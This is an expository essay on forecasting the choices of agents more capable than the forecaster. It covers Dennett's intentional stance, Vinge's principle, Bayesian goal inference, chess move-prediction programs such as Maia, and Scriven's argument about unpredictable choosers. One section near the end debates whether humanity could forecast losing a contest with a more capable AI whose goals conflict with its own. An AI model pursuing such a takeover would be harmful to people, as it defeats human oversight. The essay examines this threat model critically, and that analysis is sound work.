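# Predicting the choices of agents more capable than their modellers

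## What it means to predict an agent's choice

Predicting an agent's choice means forecasting which of several options a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program will take. Most such forecasts, in daily life as much as in economics, psychology and artificial intelligence, rest on the assumption that the agent has goals and beliefs and chooses well given them. The modeller (whoever makes the forecast, whether a person, a program or another player in the same game) works out which option would serve the agent best and predicts that one. For example, a shopkeeper who puts two identical tins on the shelf at different prices can expect the cheaper one to sell first while knowing very little about the customers.

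One way to predict an agent's choice is to work out which option is best. A shopkeeper can do this when a customer is comparing two prices, because the shopkeeper can compare them equally well. The method is harder to use when the agent is better than the modeller at finding the best option. A weak chess player can try to predict a champion's next move by looking for the strongest move on the board, but a player who could reliably find that move would not be weak. The method seems to require the modeller to already have the ability that makes the agent hard to predict.

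### Dennett's stance and Vinge's story

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) set out the philosophical basis for this method in *Intentional Systems*, also using chess as his example. He described three ways a person playing against a chess computer might predict its moves. The physical stance traces the physics of the machine, and the design stance follows its program step by step. The best programs of the time were already too complex for either, so the opponent's best hope was to work out the most rational move given the machine's goals and information. Dennett called this the intentional stance. The prediction is the same whether or not the computer "really" has beliefs. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) laid out the steps. The modeller decides to treat the thing as a rational agent, works out what beliefs it ought to have given its place in the world and its purpose, does the same for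 its desires, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

Dennett saw that such predictions are precarious. The modeller may not know the computer's goals and information, these may not single out one best move, or the modeller may be "not so good as the computer is" at finding it. He didn't discuss this last difficulty further, which was reasonable in 1971, when strong human players still beat the best programs.

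The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge met the same difficulty as an author. In *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, he recalls setting out in 1962, while still at school, to write about the first man with a direct link from mind to computer. He wrote about a chimpanzee instead and put off the "important" story, the one with a human hero. When he later tried something of the kind, the editor John W. Campbell sent a rejection letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that writers meet this problem whenever they imagine intelligences greater than their own, and he advised them to keep such characters offstage. Arbital's *Vinge's Law*, an entry in an online reference work, reprints the remark and gives the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's version, that characters cannot be much smarter than their authors. Vinge's principle, the non-fictional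 counterpart, is that one cannot predict exactly what a more capable agent will do in the domain where it is more capable. An author can get round the law in some ways, for example by spending months on a puzzle that the character solves in seconds, or by choosing only puzzles that the character can solve. A modeller may sometimes have the extra time, but cannot choose which problems the agent faces.

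### Goals, beliefs and expected utility

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts something as an agent if it would change how it acts if its actions had different effects. A firm will change its price if it learns that its customers have become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it will stay the same if the pipe widens.

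An agent's goal is a ranking of outcomes, which a utility function turns into numbers, higher for the outcomes it prefers. Its beliefs are the probabilities it gives to states of the world and to the results of its actions. The expected utility of an action *a* is the average utility of its possible outcomes *o*, weighted by how probable each one is:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Kenton and colleagues use the example of a mouse in the middle one of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intended with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way otherwise. Its utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. Setting off to the right has an expected utility of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and setting off to the left has 0.30. A modeller who knows these figures predicts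 that the mouse will set off to the right.

The usual justification for describing agents in this way comes from representation theorems, the best known of which is von Neumann and Morgenstern's (1944). *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that these theorems show that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms of rationality, some utility function represents them. *vingean agency*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, points out that the theorems adopt the standpoint of someone who can already predict all the agent's decisions, including hypothetical ones it will never face, and who then describes those decisions in terms of probabilities and utilities. The theorems are therefore of limited help to a forecaster, who does not yet have those predictions.

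An agent is more capable than its modeller in a domain if it can find better ways to achieve its goals there than the modeller can. A champion at one game may therefore be hopeless at another. *Vingean Agency* describes the extreme case, in which Bob believes that Alice knows everything he knows and possibly more. Bob expects her actions to be at least as effective as the best plan he can think of. Beyond that, he can use only her goals to predict what she will do. He has little need to model her beliefs separately, because he does not think she is mistaken about anything. If he knows that she wants cheese and sees her turn left, he concludes that there is probably cheese on the left.

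### Acts, outcomes and excluded options

Bob is poorly placed to predict which way Alice will turn, but much better placed to predict whether she will get the cheese. The first is an act prediction, a forecast of the particular choice an agent will make. The second is an outcome prediction, a forecast of the result an agent will bring about that doesn't specify the choices leading to it.

In a thought experiment from *Vingean uncertainty*, another LessWrong text, a modeller predicts the same moves for two chess players but expects different results. Suppose that on every turn of a game against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, the modeller writes down a probability for each legal move. A second player, RandomBlue, draws its moves at random from those probabilities. The modeller's act predictions for the two players are identical in any given position,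 yet he expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. Someone with unlimited computing power could not hold both views, since multiplying out the move probabilities to the end of the game would fix the probabilities of the result. A limited modeller can reasonably hold both, because he knows that Deep Blue chooses its moves to win. If RandomBlue makes a surprising move, it is probably a blunder, whereas a surprising move from Deep Blue probably means that the modeller has overlooked something.

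Ruling options out is a form of prediction that falls between naming the act and naming only the result. Dennett observed that a typical chess position offers many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen worth considering. Similarly, a modeller cannot foresee a stock trader's exact purchases but may be very confident that he will not buy utilities today. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) formalise this idea in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They call an AI system weakly predictable in a new situation if at least one decision is provably not its best under every model of the system that fits the evidence, and strongly predictable if all decisions but one can be ruled out this way. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if the dangerous decisions are among those ruled out. In chess, though, ruling out a move is only as reliable as the modeller's judgement that it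 is not worth considering, and strong players win games with moves that weaker players had dismissed.

### Three families of model

*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) defines a model of an agent as a function that takes in some of the observed history and returns a prediction, such as the agent's next action or current goal. The simplest such models only count past actions. In fictitious play, a method from 1951, each player assumes that the other will keep choosing each action as often as before. Counting doesn't require the modeller to judge which action is best, but it gives no guidance in a situation without precedent. Bayesian, game-theoretic and causal models all go further by using the agent's reasons to predict its choices.

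A Bayesian modeller infers an agent's goals and beliefs from its past choices and uses them to forecast its next choice. To update the probability of each goal after a choice, the modeller multiplies its prior probability by the probability that an agent with that goal would have made that choice, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Psychologists call this procedure inverse planning, and *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* reviews evidence that it closely matches how people infer one another's goals and beliefs, sometimes from a single action. People also use an agent's habits to predict its choices. In an experiment described in *Interactive cognitive maps support flexible behavior under threat*, participants accurately learned a virtual agent's preferences by watching it, but a combination of goal inference and simple learning of its habits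 best explained their predictions of its moves.

Game theory deals with situations in which each agent's best choice depends on what the others choose. A best response is the choice with the highest expected payoff, given a belief about what the others will do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others. The modeller solves the game for its equilibria and predicts that the players will be in one. Games often have several equilibria. When two drivers meet on a narrow road, for example, both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. *The Paradox of Social Interaction* notes that how people settle on the same equilibrium is then a puzzle in itself. In other games, every equilibrium requires at least one player to choose at random. If a penalty taker always shot to one side, the goalkeeper would dive there,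 so in equilibrium the taker uses a mixed strategy, which chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. Even a modeller who has solved this game perfectly can predict only the probability of each action. This limit arises because the taker's choice responds to what others predict, and it would remain even if the goalkeeper were cleverer than the taker.

Modellers use causal models to forecast what an agent will do after its situation changes. The modeller writes down how each variable depends on the others (a structural causal model) and works out what follows from changing one of them. If the mouse's cheese is now on the left with probability 0.9, the two expected utilities swap and the model predicts a turn to the left. It also predicts a left turn if the cheese stays put but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse slips three times in four, because the mouse is then more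 likely to end up on the right by setting off to the left. Both forecasts assume that the mouse knows about the change. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish interventions made before the agent settles on its policy from those made afterwards. If someone moves the cheese after the mouse has settled on going right, it still goes right.

### One choice observed, one choice forecast

Real agents do not always take their best option, and a model that gave every other option a probability of zero would collapse at the first lapse. Most Bayesian models of choice therefore use a noisy choice rule, under which better options are more probable but never certain:

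P(a) = exp(b × EU(a)) / Σ exp(b × EU(a′))

The sum is over all the agent's options *a′*. When *b* is 0, the agent chooses at random, and as *b* grows, it gets closer to always choosing the best option. Different fields call this rule Boltzmann rationality, softmax, logit or quantal response.

Suppose that a courier wants to save either time or money, and that a modeller gives each goal a probability of one half. On Monday the courier can take a toll road or a slower back road. On Tuesday he has to cross a river, by a ferry that charges or by a free bridge some way upstream. The modeller gives the options these utilities and sets *b* at 1:

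| Courier's goal | Toll road | Back road | Ferry | Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save time | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Save money | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

A courier who wants to save time takes the back road with probability 1 / (e³ + 1), or 0.05. One who wants to save money takes it with probability e / (e + 1), or 0.73. On Monday the modeller sees the courier take the back road. By Bayes' rule,

P(save money | back road) = (0.5 × 0.73) / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.94

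On Tuesday, a courier who wants to save money takes the bridge with probability 0.88, and one who wants to save time takes it with probability 0.27. The forecast for the bridge is 0.94 × 0.88 + 0.06 × 0.27 = 0.84. Before Monday it would have been 0.57. The modeller has never seen this courier at a river, so a count of past choices would not have helped.

### When the modeller has the values wrong

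Every figure in that table is the modeller's own estimate. Suppose roadworks had blocked the toll road on Monday, and the courier knew this but the modeller did not. For a courier in a hurry, the true values were then 0 for the toll road and 3 for the back road, so he would have taken the back road with probability 0.95. If the values for a courier who wants to save money stay as they were, the correct probability that he wants to save money, given Monday's choice, is 0.43, and the forecast for the bridge falls to 0.53. The modeller was 94 percent sure that the courier wanted to save money, although the evidence slightly disfavoured it, and he could not have detected the error from the calculation. Here the modeller only lacked a fact that the courier knew, but a modeller who has all the facts and cannot work out what follows from them, as in chess, fills in the table wrongly in the same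 way.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study modellers who are wrong about which options the agent has. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping made it the only one she noticed. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper packet infers that she likes flashy wrapping. A more capable agent presents the opposite case, because it has options the modeller has not thought of. The paper also simulates this case, using a program whose model included only some of a simulated human's options. When the human chose an option in the model, the program tended to become overconfident about the human's goals, though in the median run the mistake did not make the program's later actions worse.

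According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), a wrong value of *b*, however wrong, does no serious harm to the inference of goals, because it scales all the inferred utilities together and leaves their order unchanged. But an arbitrarily small error about how actions lead to results can produce a large error about what the agent wants. Less capable modellers are prone to this problem because they know too little about how actions lead to results.

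The table also assumes that the courier chooses well. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, instead consider an agent that is still learning how to reach its goals. They prove that some methods can recover the goals from its behaviour, but that in other cases no such guarantee is possible. The problem is harder if the modeller has no idea how well the agent chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone does not uniquely determine an agent's goal and its way of pursuing it, even if the modeller prefers simple explanations. For example, an agent that pursues a goal perfectly behaves just like one that has the opposite goal and always does the worst it can. The same behaviour therefore fits several models of the agent, and even a cleverer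 modeller would need a further assumption about how the agent reasons to choose between them.

How much all this should worry a modeller depends on how close the model is to the agent's real behaviour. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove two relevant results in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. The first is that when actions vary continuously, there is always some possible agent that behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose goals the modeller gets badly wrong. They had to contrive that agent by altering its behaviour at exactly the actions the modeller observed. The second result assumes that behaviour varies smoothly with goals, in the sense that an action that becomes less likely as some goal gains weight does not become more likely again as that goal gains more weight. The expected error about goals is then at most proportional to the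 average distance between the model and the agent's real behaviour. In their tests, on grid worlds and a game of landing a spacecraft, small errors in the model did lead to small errors about goals. This is reassuring for anyone modelling ordinary human lapses, but it helps less with a more capable agent. The measure of distance grows large whenever the agent regularly does things to which the model gave a very low probability, and a modeller who has missed the point of a strong move will give it a low probability.

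## A chess champion seen by a weaker player

Chess shows this problem in a simple form. Both players see the whole board, so the champion has no facts that the weaker player lacks. He also has little need to hide his intentions, because the best move usually remains the best even if the opponent foresees it. The champion's advantage is in working out what follows from the position. Chess is also convenient to study, because ratings measure each player's strength and websites keep records of hundreds of millions of games.

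### The argument for Vinge's principle

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* sets out the argument using Deep Blue. Suppose a weaker player could predict the exact move Deep Blue would make in any position. He could play that move on each of his own turns, and he would then play as well as Deep Blue. But he is a weaker player, so there must be positions in which he cannot predict Deep Blue's move.

This means that a weaker player who uses only his own skill cannot predict every move the champion makes, but it does not establish how many he will get wrong. A beginner can usually foresee, for example, that a champion whose queen has just been taken will take the opposing queen if he can. A large difference in strength may come from a few moves in each game, and the weaker player may be able to foresee most of the others.

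The argument also doesn't limit what a modeller can do with help. A reader of the Arbital entry objects that a person could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by working through its program on paper. This is true in principle, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person examining one a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search. A person who finished the calculation could also play the resulting move, so access to a copy gives the modeller the agent's skill as well as the prediction. Similarly, a program that learns to imitate the agent from records of its games plays as well as the agent if it predicts every move, but may still be much weaker if it predicts only most of them. A modeller may also beat a stronger program by finding a particular flaw in it, as amateurs have done in Go.

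The principle applies only in domains where someone can be more capable than the modeller. *Vingean uncertainty* notes that it may fail in very simple, closed domains, where the best play is already known. An adult who has learned noughts and crosses can predict that even the most powerful computer will block a line of two.

The converse of the principle is false, because a player can be as good as the champion and still fail to predict his moves. The champion sometimes makes mistakes, and he has habits that decide between equally good moves. A perfect player who always predicted the best move would be wrong whenever the champion missed it.

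### What a belief in skill predicts

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asks what a weak chess player expects to see when he believes that Garry Kasparov is a strong player but cannot foresee his moves. The essay's example is a game between Kasparov and an ordinary grandmaster, Mr G. The weak player can guess either man's next move only by finding the best move he can, so in any given position he makes the same guess for both. His belief that Kasparov is better changes only his forecast of the result. He thinks the game is more likely to end in one of the many positions that count as a win for Kasparov.

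The Elo rating system turns this belief into a number. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected score is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. If Mr G's rating is 300 points below Kasparov's, Kasparov's expected score is 0.85, which someone who does not know how the pieces move can calculate from the two ratings. Magnus Carlsen's rating peaked at 2882 in 2014, and engine rating lists put Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, roughly 770 points higher. Stockfish's expected score against him would then be 1 / (1 + 10^(−770/400)) = 1 / 1.012, or about 0.99. This figure is rough because Stockfish's rating comes from games against other programs, while Carlsen's comes from games against people.

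A weak player can also give probabilities to a champion's moves. Yudkowsky argues that these can be well calibrated, meaning that the champion makes the moves labelled "10 percent" about one time in ten. *Vingean uncertainty* describes a trivial way to achieve this. If there are 20 legal moves, the weak player can give each a probability of 5 percent. These probabilities are perfectly calibrated but don't help predict which move the champion will make.

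He can do better by using the little chess he knows. A move's surprise is usually measured in bits, as −log₂ of the probability the modeller gave it. If he gives every move 5 percent, each move brings 4.3 bits of surprise. Suppose he instead gives 50 percent to the move he likes best, divides the rest equally among ten others and rules out the remaining nine as blunders. He now expects a surprise of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4.3 = 2.7 bits. If he is well calibrated, his surprise over many such positions will average 2.7 bits, so he can predict his average surprise without knowing which moves will surprise him. If the average is higher, he has been overconfident.

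Good probabilities for each move do not guarantee good play. A program called Allie is a close counterpart of RandomBlue, the imaginary player that draws its moves from a modeller's probabilities. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained Allie on 91 million human games to predict the next move. One version played online by drawing moves at random from its predictions for a player with its opponent's rating. It was roughly a match for players rated below 2100, but scored only 11.1 percent against players above 2400. Another version looked ahead before moving, and searched for longer where it predicted a human would think for longer. Against opponents rated about 2500, it performed like a player rated 2528, compared with 2136 for the version that drew at random. Despite this gap of almost 400 points, the two versions predicted human moves almost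 equally well, with 55.9 and 55.7 percent correct.

### Learning from moves one could not predict

A weak player sees a champion the way Bob saw Alice, as someone who knows at least as much as he does. The AI researcher Abram Demski calls this Vingean agency. The player uses his own view of the position as a proxy for the champion's, and revises his view when the champion moves.

For example, suppose that the champion gives up his queen for no visible return. Beforehand, the observer thought there was a 2 percent chance that this sacrifice would work. He believes that a champion would play it nine times in ten if it worked and once in a thousand if it did not. By Bayes' rule,

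P(works | champion plays it) = (0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.001) = 0.95

If a beginner who could not tell good sacrifices from bad ones had played the same move, the probability would have stayed at 2 percent. The observer has learned something about the position from a choice he did not foresee, although he still cannot say why the sacrifice works. The method requires that he know nothing relevant that the champion doesn't. Otherwise, he would have to track the champion's beliefs separately from his own.

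Demski observes that Vingean agency disappears if the observer becomes the more capable of the two. Someone who can follow all of the champion's calculations, including the mistaken ones, can predict the move from them and no longer has to reason from the champion's wish to win. Most cases fall in between, with each side knowing things the other does not. The same creature can also look different to different observers. Someone who doesn't know how ants find the food in a kitchen may predict only that they will find it, while someone who does know can predict their route.

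*Relative Abstracted Agency*, an online essay, divides this range into five methods. An amateur predicting the result of a game against Stockfish relies only on the program's goal. A competent player facing a weakened Stockfish that he can sometimes beat asks what he would do in its place. Against Deep Blue, Kasparov offered material to steer the game into slow, strategic positions because he thought the program was better at calculation than at strategy. The other two methods treat the target as a mechanism or simulate it in full. The essay proposes measuring how far a modeller should treat something as an agent by dividing the value to him of one more bit of information about its goals by the value of one more bit about its physical state. The ratio is high for a weak player watching a champion, because it would help him to learn that the champion needs only a draw to win the tournament,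 but not to learn a fact about one of the champion's neurons.

### Programs that predict human moves

Researchers have measured how much partial prediction is possible, mostly by training programs to predict people. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, first tested how well existing engines predicted human moves in games from the website Lichess. They left out opening moves, which players often know by heart, and moves made with under 30 seconds on the clock. Stockfish chose the same move as the human player in 33 to 41 percent of positions. Leela, an engine that learned chess by playing against itself, reached 46 percent at best. Limiting how far Stockfish could look ahead weakened it but did not make it play like a weak human. Every version predicted stronger players better than weaker ones, and the strongest versions best predicted players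 at almost every level.

They then trained nine neural networks, called Maia, each on 12 million human games between players in one rating band. The bands ranged from 1100 to 1900. Maia predicts the move a player at that level is most likely to make, without searching future moves. Adding such a search reduced its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. The networks were most accurate for players near the level they were trained on, and the peak accuracies the paper reports range from 50.8 to 52.9 percent.

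Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, replaced the nine networks with a single one that takes both players' ratings as inputs. It learned from 169 million games, and its predictions change more smoothly as the rating rises. They compared it with its predecessors and the engines on players at three levels:

| Percentage of human moves predicted | Rated up to 1600 | 1600 to 2000 | Over 2000 |
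|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish (looking 15 half-moves ahead) | 36.9 | 39.8 | 44.6 |
| Leela (strongest version tested) | 40.0 | 44.3 | 47.8 |
| Maia trained on players rated about 1100 | 51.5 | 49.1 | 45.9 |
| Maia trained on players rated about 1900 | 48.5 | 52.3 | 53.2 |
| Maia-2 | 51.7 | 54.2 | 53.9 |

The engines play far better than anyone in the table, but they are designed to find the best move, so they predict a human's move correctly only when the human finds it too. Weaker players find it less often, so the engines are least accurate for the players they could beat most easily. A more capable modeller still needs to know what mistakes the agent makes. Maia-2 learned this from game records, although it too was less accurate on worse moves.

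Maia-2 can imitate weak players while representing much that they overlook. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied positions in which it predicts a blunder from low-rated players and the best move from high-rated ones. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal states. The classifiers were about 96 percent accurate whatever rating the network was imitating. When they retrained only the network's last layer, which turns those internal states into moves, its rate of choosing the best move in these positions rose from 14.4 to 82.8 percent in the lowest rating band. Maia-2's situation is therefore very different from that of a weak player predicting a champion.

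Accuracy has continued to rise, though slowly. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports 57.1 percent for Maia-3 on a test where Maia-2 gets 52.0. It suggests that accuracy on weak and middling players levels off at around 50 percent because those players are inconsistent. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), which adapts Maia-2 to individual players, also notes that even one person does not always choose the same move in the same position. A better modeller could not remove this kind of error. Strong players are more consistent, but their reasons are harder to work out. Making the network larger improved its predictions of strong players several times as much as its predictions of weak ones.

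Searching ahead through possible moves made Maia worse at predicting ordinary players, but it helps with very strong ones. It improved Allie's predictions of players rated 2300 and above. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) gave Stockfish's analysis of the most likely moves to a program that adjusts Maia-3's forecasts. This raised accuracy from 60.1 to 66.1 percent in fast games by players rated over 3000 on Lichess. The gains below 2800 were tiny, but Carlson supplied little engine analysis at that level, so the comparison doesn't show at what rating the analysis starts to help. The improvement for the strongest players is what we would expect from Vinge's principle, since the predictor was using an engine stronger than they are. Maia-3 was already good at ruling moves out. Even for players over 3000, the move played was among its sixteen most likely 99.7 percent of the time, although some positions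 have fewer than sixteen legal moves.

A program can predict more than half of a far stronger player's moves. Monroe and colleagues also trained small networks, which did not look ahead, on games that Leela had played against itself with the help of search. The networks matched Leela's preferred move in 57 to 59 percent of positions. They could not have reached 100 percent however strong they were, because Leela's choices in those games were partly random and some positions have several equally good moves. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that the Maia trained on players rated about 1100 agreed with the strongest Leela in 57 percent of positions.

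### Forty moves in a row

A modeller who predicts each move with 50 percent accuracy is very unlikely to predict a whole game. If the successes are independent, the chance of predicting 40 moves in a row is 0.5^40, or about one in a trillion. At Maia-3's 57.1 percent, it is about one in five billion. A modeller would need 98.3 percent accuracy per move to have an even chance of predicting all 40.

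Treating the predictions as independent is a simplification, because some moves are much easier to predict than others. If the chances vary within a game but still average 50 percent, the chance of predicting all 40 moves is even lower, because the product of numbers with a given average is largest when they are all equal. If some whole games are easier to predict than others, the overall chance is higher, because the easy games account for most of the successes. Neither correction brings the overall chance close to the 0.99 that the Elo formula gives for Stockfish's score against Carlsen.

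### Beyond the chessboard

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy extends the argument to everything an AI system might do. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), he argues that a person who could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, a system more intelligent than any human, could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent. This contradicts the definition, so Yampolskiy concludes that people cannot precisely and consistently predict such a system's actions, even if they know its final goals. He accepts that statistical forecasts may still do better than chance.

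The proof assumes that anyone who knows what the decision will be can carry it out. This is true in chess, where a beginner can move a queen as easily as a champion can. It is often false elsewhere. A patient may know exactly which operation a surgeon is about to perform but be unable to perform it. Predicting such an agent does not make the modeller its equal, so the proof no longer reaches a contradiction. Even where the proof works, it rules out only the ability to predict every decision, and many of a superintelligence's choices might be as easy to predict as a forced recapture in chess.

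Prediction is harder outside games in one respect. The rules of chess define every legal move, so even a modeller who knows nothing else can divide his probability among them. Nobody has a complete list of the options open to an engineer or a general, so the modeller may have given no probability to the one a more capable agent chooses.

The outcome of a more capable agent's choices is easier to predict than the choices themselves. Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he is confident that they will arrive because he knows that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well and knows the city. He doesn't need to know where the journey starts. Deep Blue's programmers had similar grounds for expecting it to win. Anyone approving a successor more capable than themselves must also do so without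 knowing exactly what it will do.

Some people who expect advanced AI to be dangerous argue that nobody can predict how Stockfish will beat a human at chess, only that it will, and that the same would be true of an AI system more capable than humanity whose goals conflicted with ours. Critics reply that this comparison assumes most of what is in dispute. Stockfish has a known goal, the rules define a win, and one side's gain is the other's loss. There might be many advanced AI systems rather than one, their goals might not conflict with humanity's, and "winning" could mean anything from owning more resources than people do to killing everyone. The critics add that outcomes are not usually easier to forecast than the steps leading to them, since, for example, predicting who will govern a country in fifty years is harder than predicting who will govern it next year.

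Defenders of the analogy answer that some endpoints are easier to forecast than the details along the way. A forecaster in London can be sure that next July will be warmer than January without knowing whether it will rain on a particular day that month. Chemists can often predict what a reaction will produce even when they cannot observe the unstable compounds that form during it.

The defenders are right that someone can predict a result without knowing the steps that lead to it. But forecasts of climate and chemical reactions rest on well-tested theory and long records, and the Elo forecast rests on the results of many games. There is no comparable record of contests between humanity and a more capable AI system. A forecast of how such a contest would end needs other evidence about the system's goals and what could stop it, such as arguments that most goals lead to the same subgoals. Without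 such evidence, a forecaster can't predict the outcome, just as a passenger can't predict where he will arrive if he doesn't know whether his friend is driving to the airport or the beach.

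## A chooser who sets out to prove the predictor wrong

Some agents do worse when others can predict their choices. A poker player loses money if the others can tell when he is bluffing, so if he learns what they expect him to do, he has a reason to do something else. By contrast, it usually does a chess champion no harm if his opponent foresees his move, and a friend driving to the airport doesn't mind if his passenger guesses the route.

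The philosopher Michael Scriven's *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) describes a person who wants above all not to be predicted, and argues that nobody could predict his choice, however much they knew about him. The philosopher David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied that the argument rests on a hidden assumption about how much calculation each side can do. The person in Scriven's argument doesn't need to be more capable than the people trying to predict him, because any difficulty in predicting him comes from how he responds to their forecasts.

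### Scriven's argument

Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, call the two sides the predictor and the avoider. Scriven's avoider chooses rationally between at least two options. Surprising the predictor is worth more to him than the largest difference in value between the options. For example, if he values tea at 3 and coffee at 5, surprise must be worth more than 2. He also knows what information the predictor has and can work out everything that follows from it before he has to choose.

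Suppose the predictor's information implies that the avoider will have coffee. The avoider can work this out too, so he has tea, and the forecast is false. True information cannot imply a false forecast, so the predictor's information must either contain a mistake or fail to imply any particular choice. Scriven stresses that this is worse for the predictor than having to keep a forecast secret, because a secret prediction is still a prediction, and here the prediction cannot be made at all.

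The predictor can't succeed by working out his forecast and then reversing it, because the avoider copies the whole calculation, including the reversal. If the calculation now ends in "tea", the avoider has coffee. Lewis and Richardson point out that further reversals don't help, because the avoider defies only the final forecast.

A third person may do better. If she knows that the predictor will say "coffee" and that the avoider will defy him, she can forecast tea, as long as the avoider isn't trying to defy her too. Scriven notes that the number of predictors an avoider can prove wrong is at most one less than the number of options he has. If there are only two drinks and two predictors name different ones, one of them must be right.

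The predictor can also win if he has information that the avoider doesn't know he has. The avoider then copies the wrong calculation, and the predictor may be able to foresee the result. Scriven advises a predictor with such a secret to save it until a lot is at stake, since acting on it may give it away.

One objection is that Scriven assumes the avoider can defy any forecast, when in fact he would have to do what we predicted if we knew everything about him. Scriven replies with an experiment on himself. Someone announces a guess about whether he will turn his head left or right, and he turns the other way. Each guess has an even chance of matching the forecast of someone who knew everything about him, so the chance that none of ten guesses matched is 1 in 1,024. This is good evidence that a person can defy a forecast he has heard, but no evidence that he can always work out a forecast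 nobody has told him, which is the ability Lewis and Richardson address in their reply.

### The compatibility premise

If a predictor fails because he lacks facts, makes mistakes or runs out of time, his failure shows only that he was not good enough. Scriven therefore needs a predictor with perfect knowledge, perfect accuracy and the ability to do enough calculation to finish. The avoider needs all three as well to copy the forecast. Both could have perfect knowledge and accuracy, but each needs to calculate more when the other does, because the predictor has to work out what the avoider will calculate and the avoider has to copy the predictor's calculations. Scriven takes for granted that some pair of amounts would let both finish, which Lewis and Richardson call the compatibility premise.

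A simple case shows how it can fail. Suppose the predictor simulates the avoider step by step and needs one more step than the avoider has. The avoider copies the predictor and needs one more step than the predictor has, to reverse the answer. If *p* and *a* are the numbers of steps available to the predictor and the avoider, they finish when

predictor: p ≥ a + 1  avoider: a ≥ p + 1

The two conditions cannot both hold. If each side instead needed ten steps plus half the number the other had, both could finish with 20 steps, and the premise would be true.

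Lewis and Richardson draw a diagram of each possibility. The vertical axis shows how much calculation is available to the predictor, and the horizontal axis shows how much is available to the avoider. In the first diagram, the area where the predictor finishes overlaps with the area where the avoider finishes, towards the upper right, where both have plenty of calculation available. In the second, the two areas never overlap, so at every point at least one side fails to finish. If only the predictor finishes, the avoider has to choose without knowing the forecast, and the forecast is correct. If the predictor doesn't finish, he can only guess, and his guess may still be right unless the avoider manages to copy it.

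Lewis and Richardson see no reason to accept the first diagram, in which both sides can finish their calculations, and a strong reason to reject it. If both could finish, a predictor who had all the facts and made no mistakes would still make a false forecast. Scriven concludes that the avoider is unpredictable, whereas Lewis and Richardson conclude that the two sides cannot both finish.

They accept that for any avoider there could be a predictor who can calculate enough to predict him, and that for any predictor there could be an avoider who can calculate enough to escape him. They reject Scriven's stronger claim that some avoider could escape every predictor. Similarly, for any number there is a larger one, but no number is larger than all the others. The weaker and stronger claims are easy to confuse in ordinary language, because "both can do enough to finish" could mean either that each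 could outdo a given opponent or that both could finish against each other.

Scriven could try to avoid the premise by giving the avoider unlimited calculation. This avoider would put off his choice until he had either copied the forecast or found out that the predictor could not finish. No finite predictor could beat him. Lewis and Richardson allow the avoider any limit, however high, but not unlimited calculation. If the avoider can be unlimited, so can the predictor. If either finished, the other could eventually finish too, and the compatibility premise would be true. So if the premise is false, neither ever finishes, and Lewis and Richardson deny that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

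This reply seems right to me for hidden forecasts, but it does little to help a predictor with fewer resources than the avoider.

### Relative computing power

When the forecast is hidden from the chooser, the outcome depends on which of the two can calculate more. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) suggests that the predictor needs only slightly more computing power than the chooser. The essay compares this to a result in computer science. If a set of programs each take at most n² steps on an input of length *n*, a single program can simulate any of them in about n^2.0001 steps. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) likewise defines predictability relative to predictors with a fixed budget of computing power, time and data.

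In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg proves close counterparts of the two claims that Lewis and Richardson accept. For every endless sequence of 0s and 1s that a program can generate, there is a predictor that gets it right, since the predictor can run that program. But any predictor will always be wrong about some such sequence, which can be produced by running the predictor and writing down the opposite of each forecast. Forecasting probabilities doesn't help, because the sequence can always continue with whichever digit the predictor gives the lower probability, and the predictor then does no better than chance.

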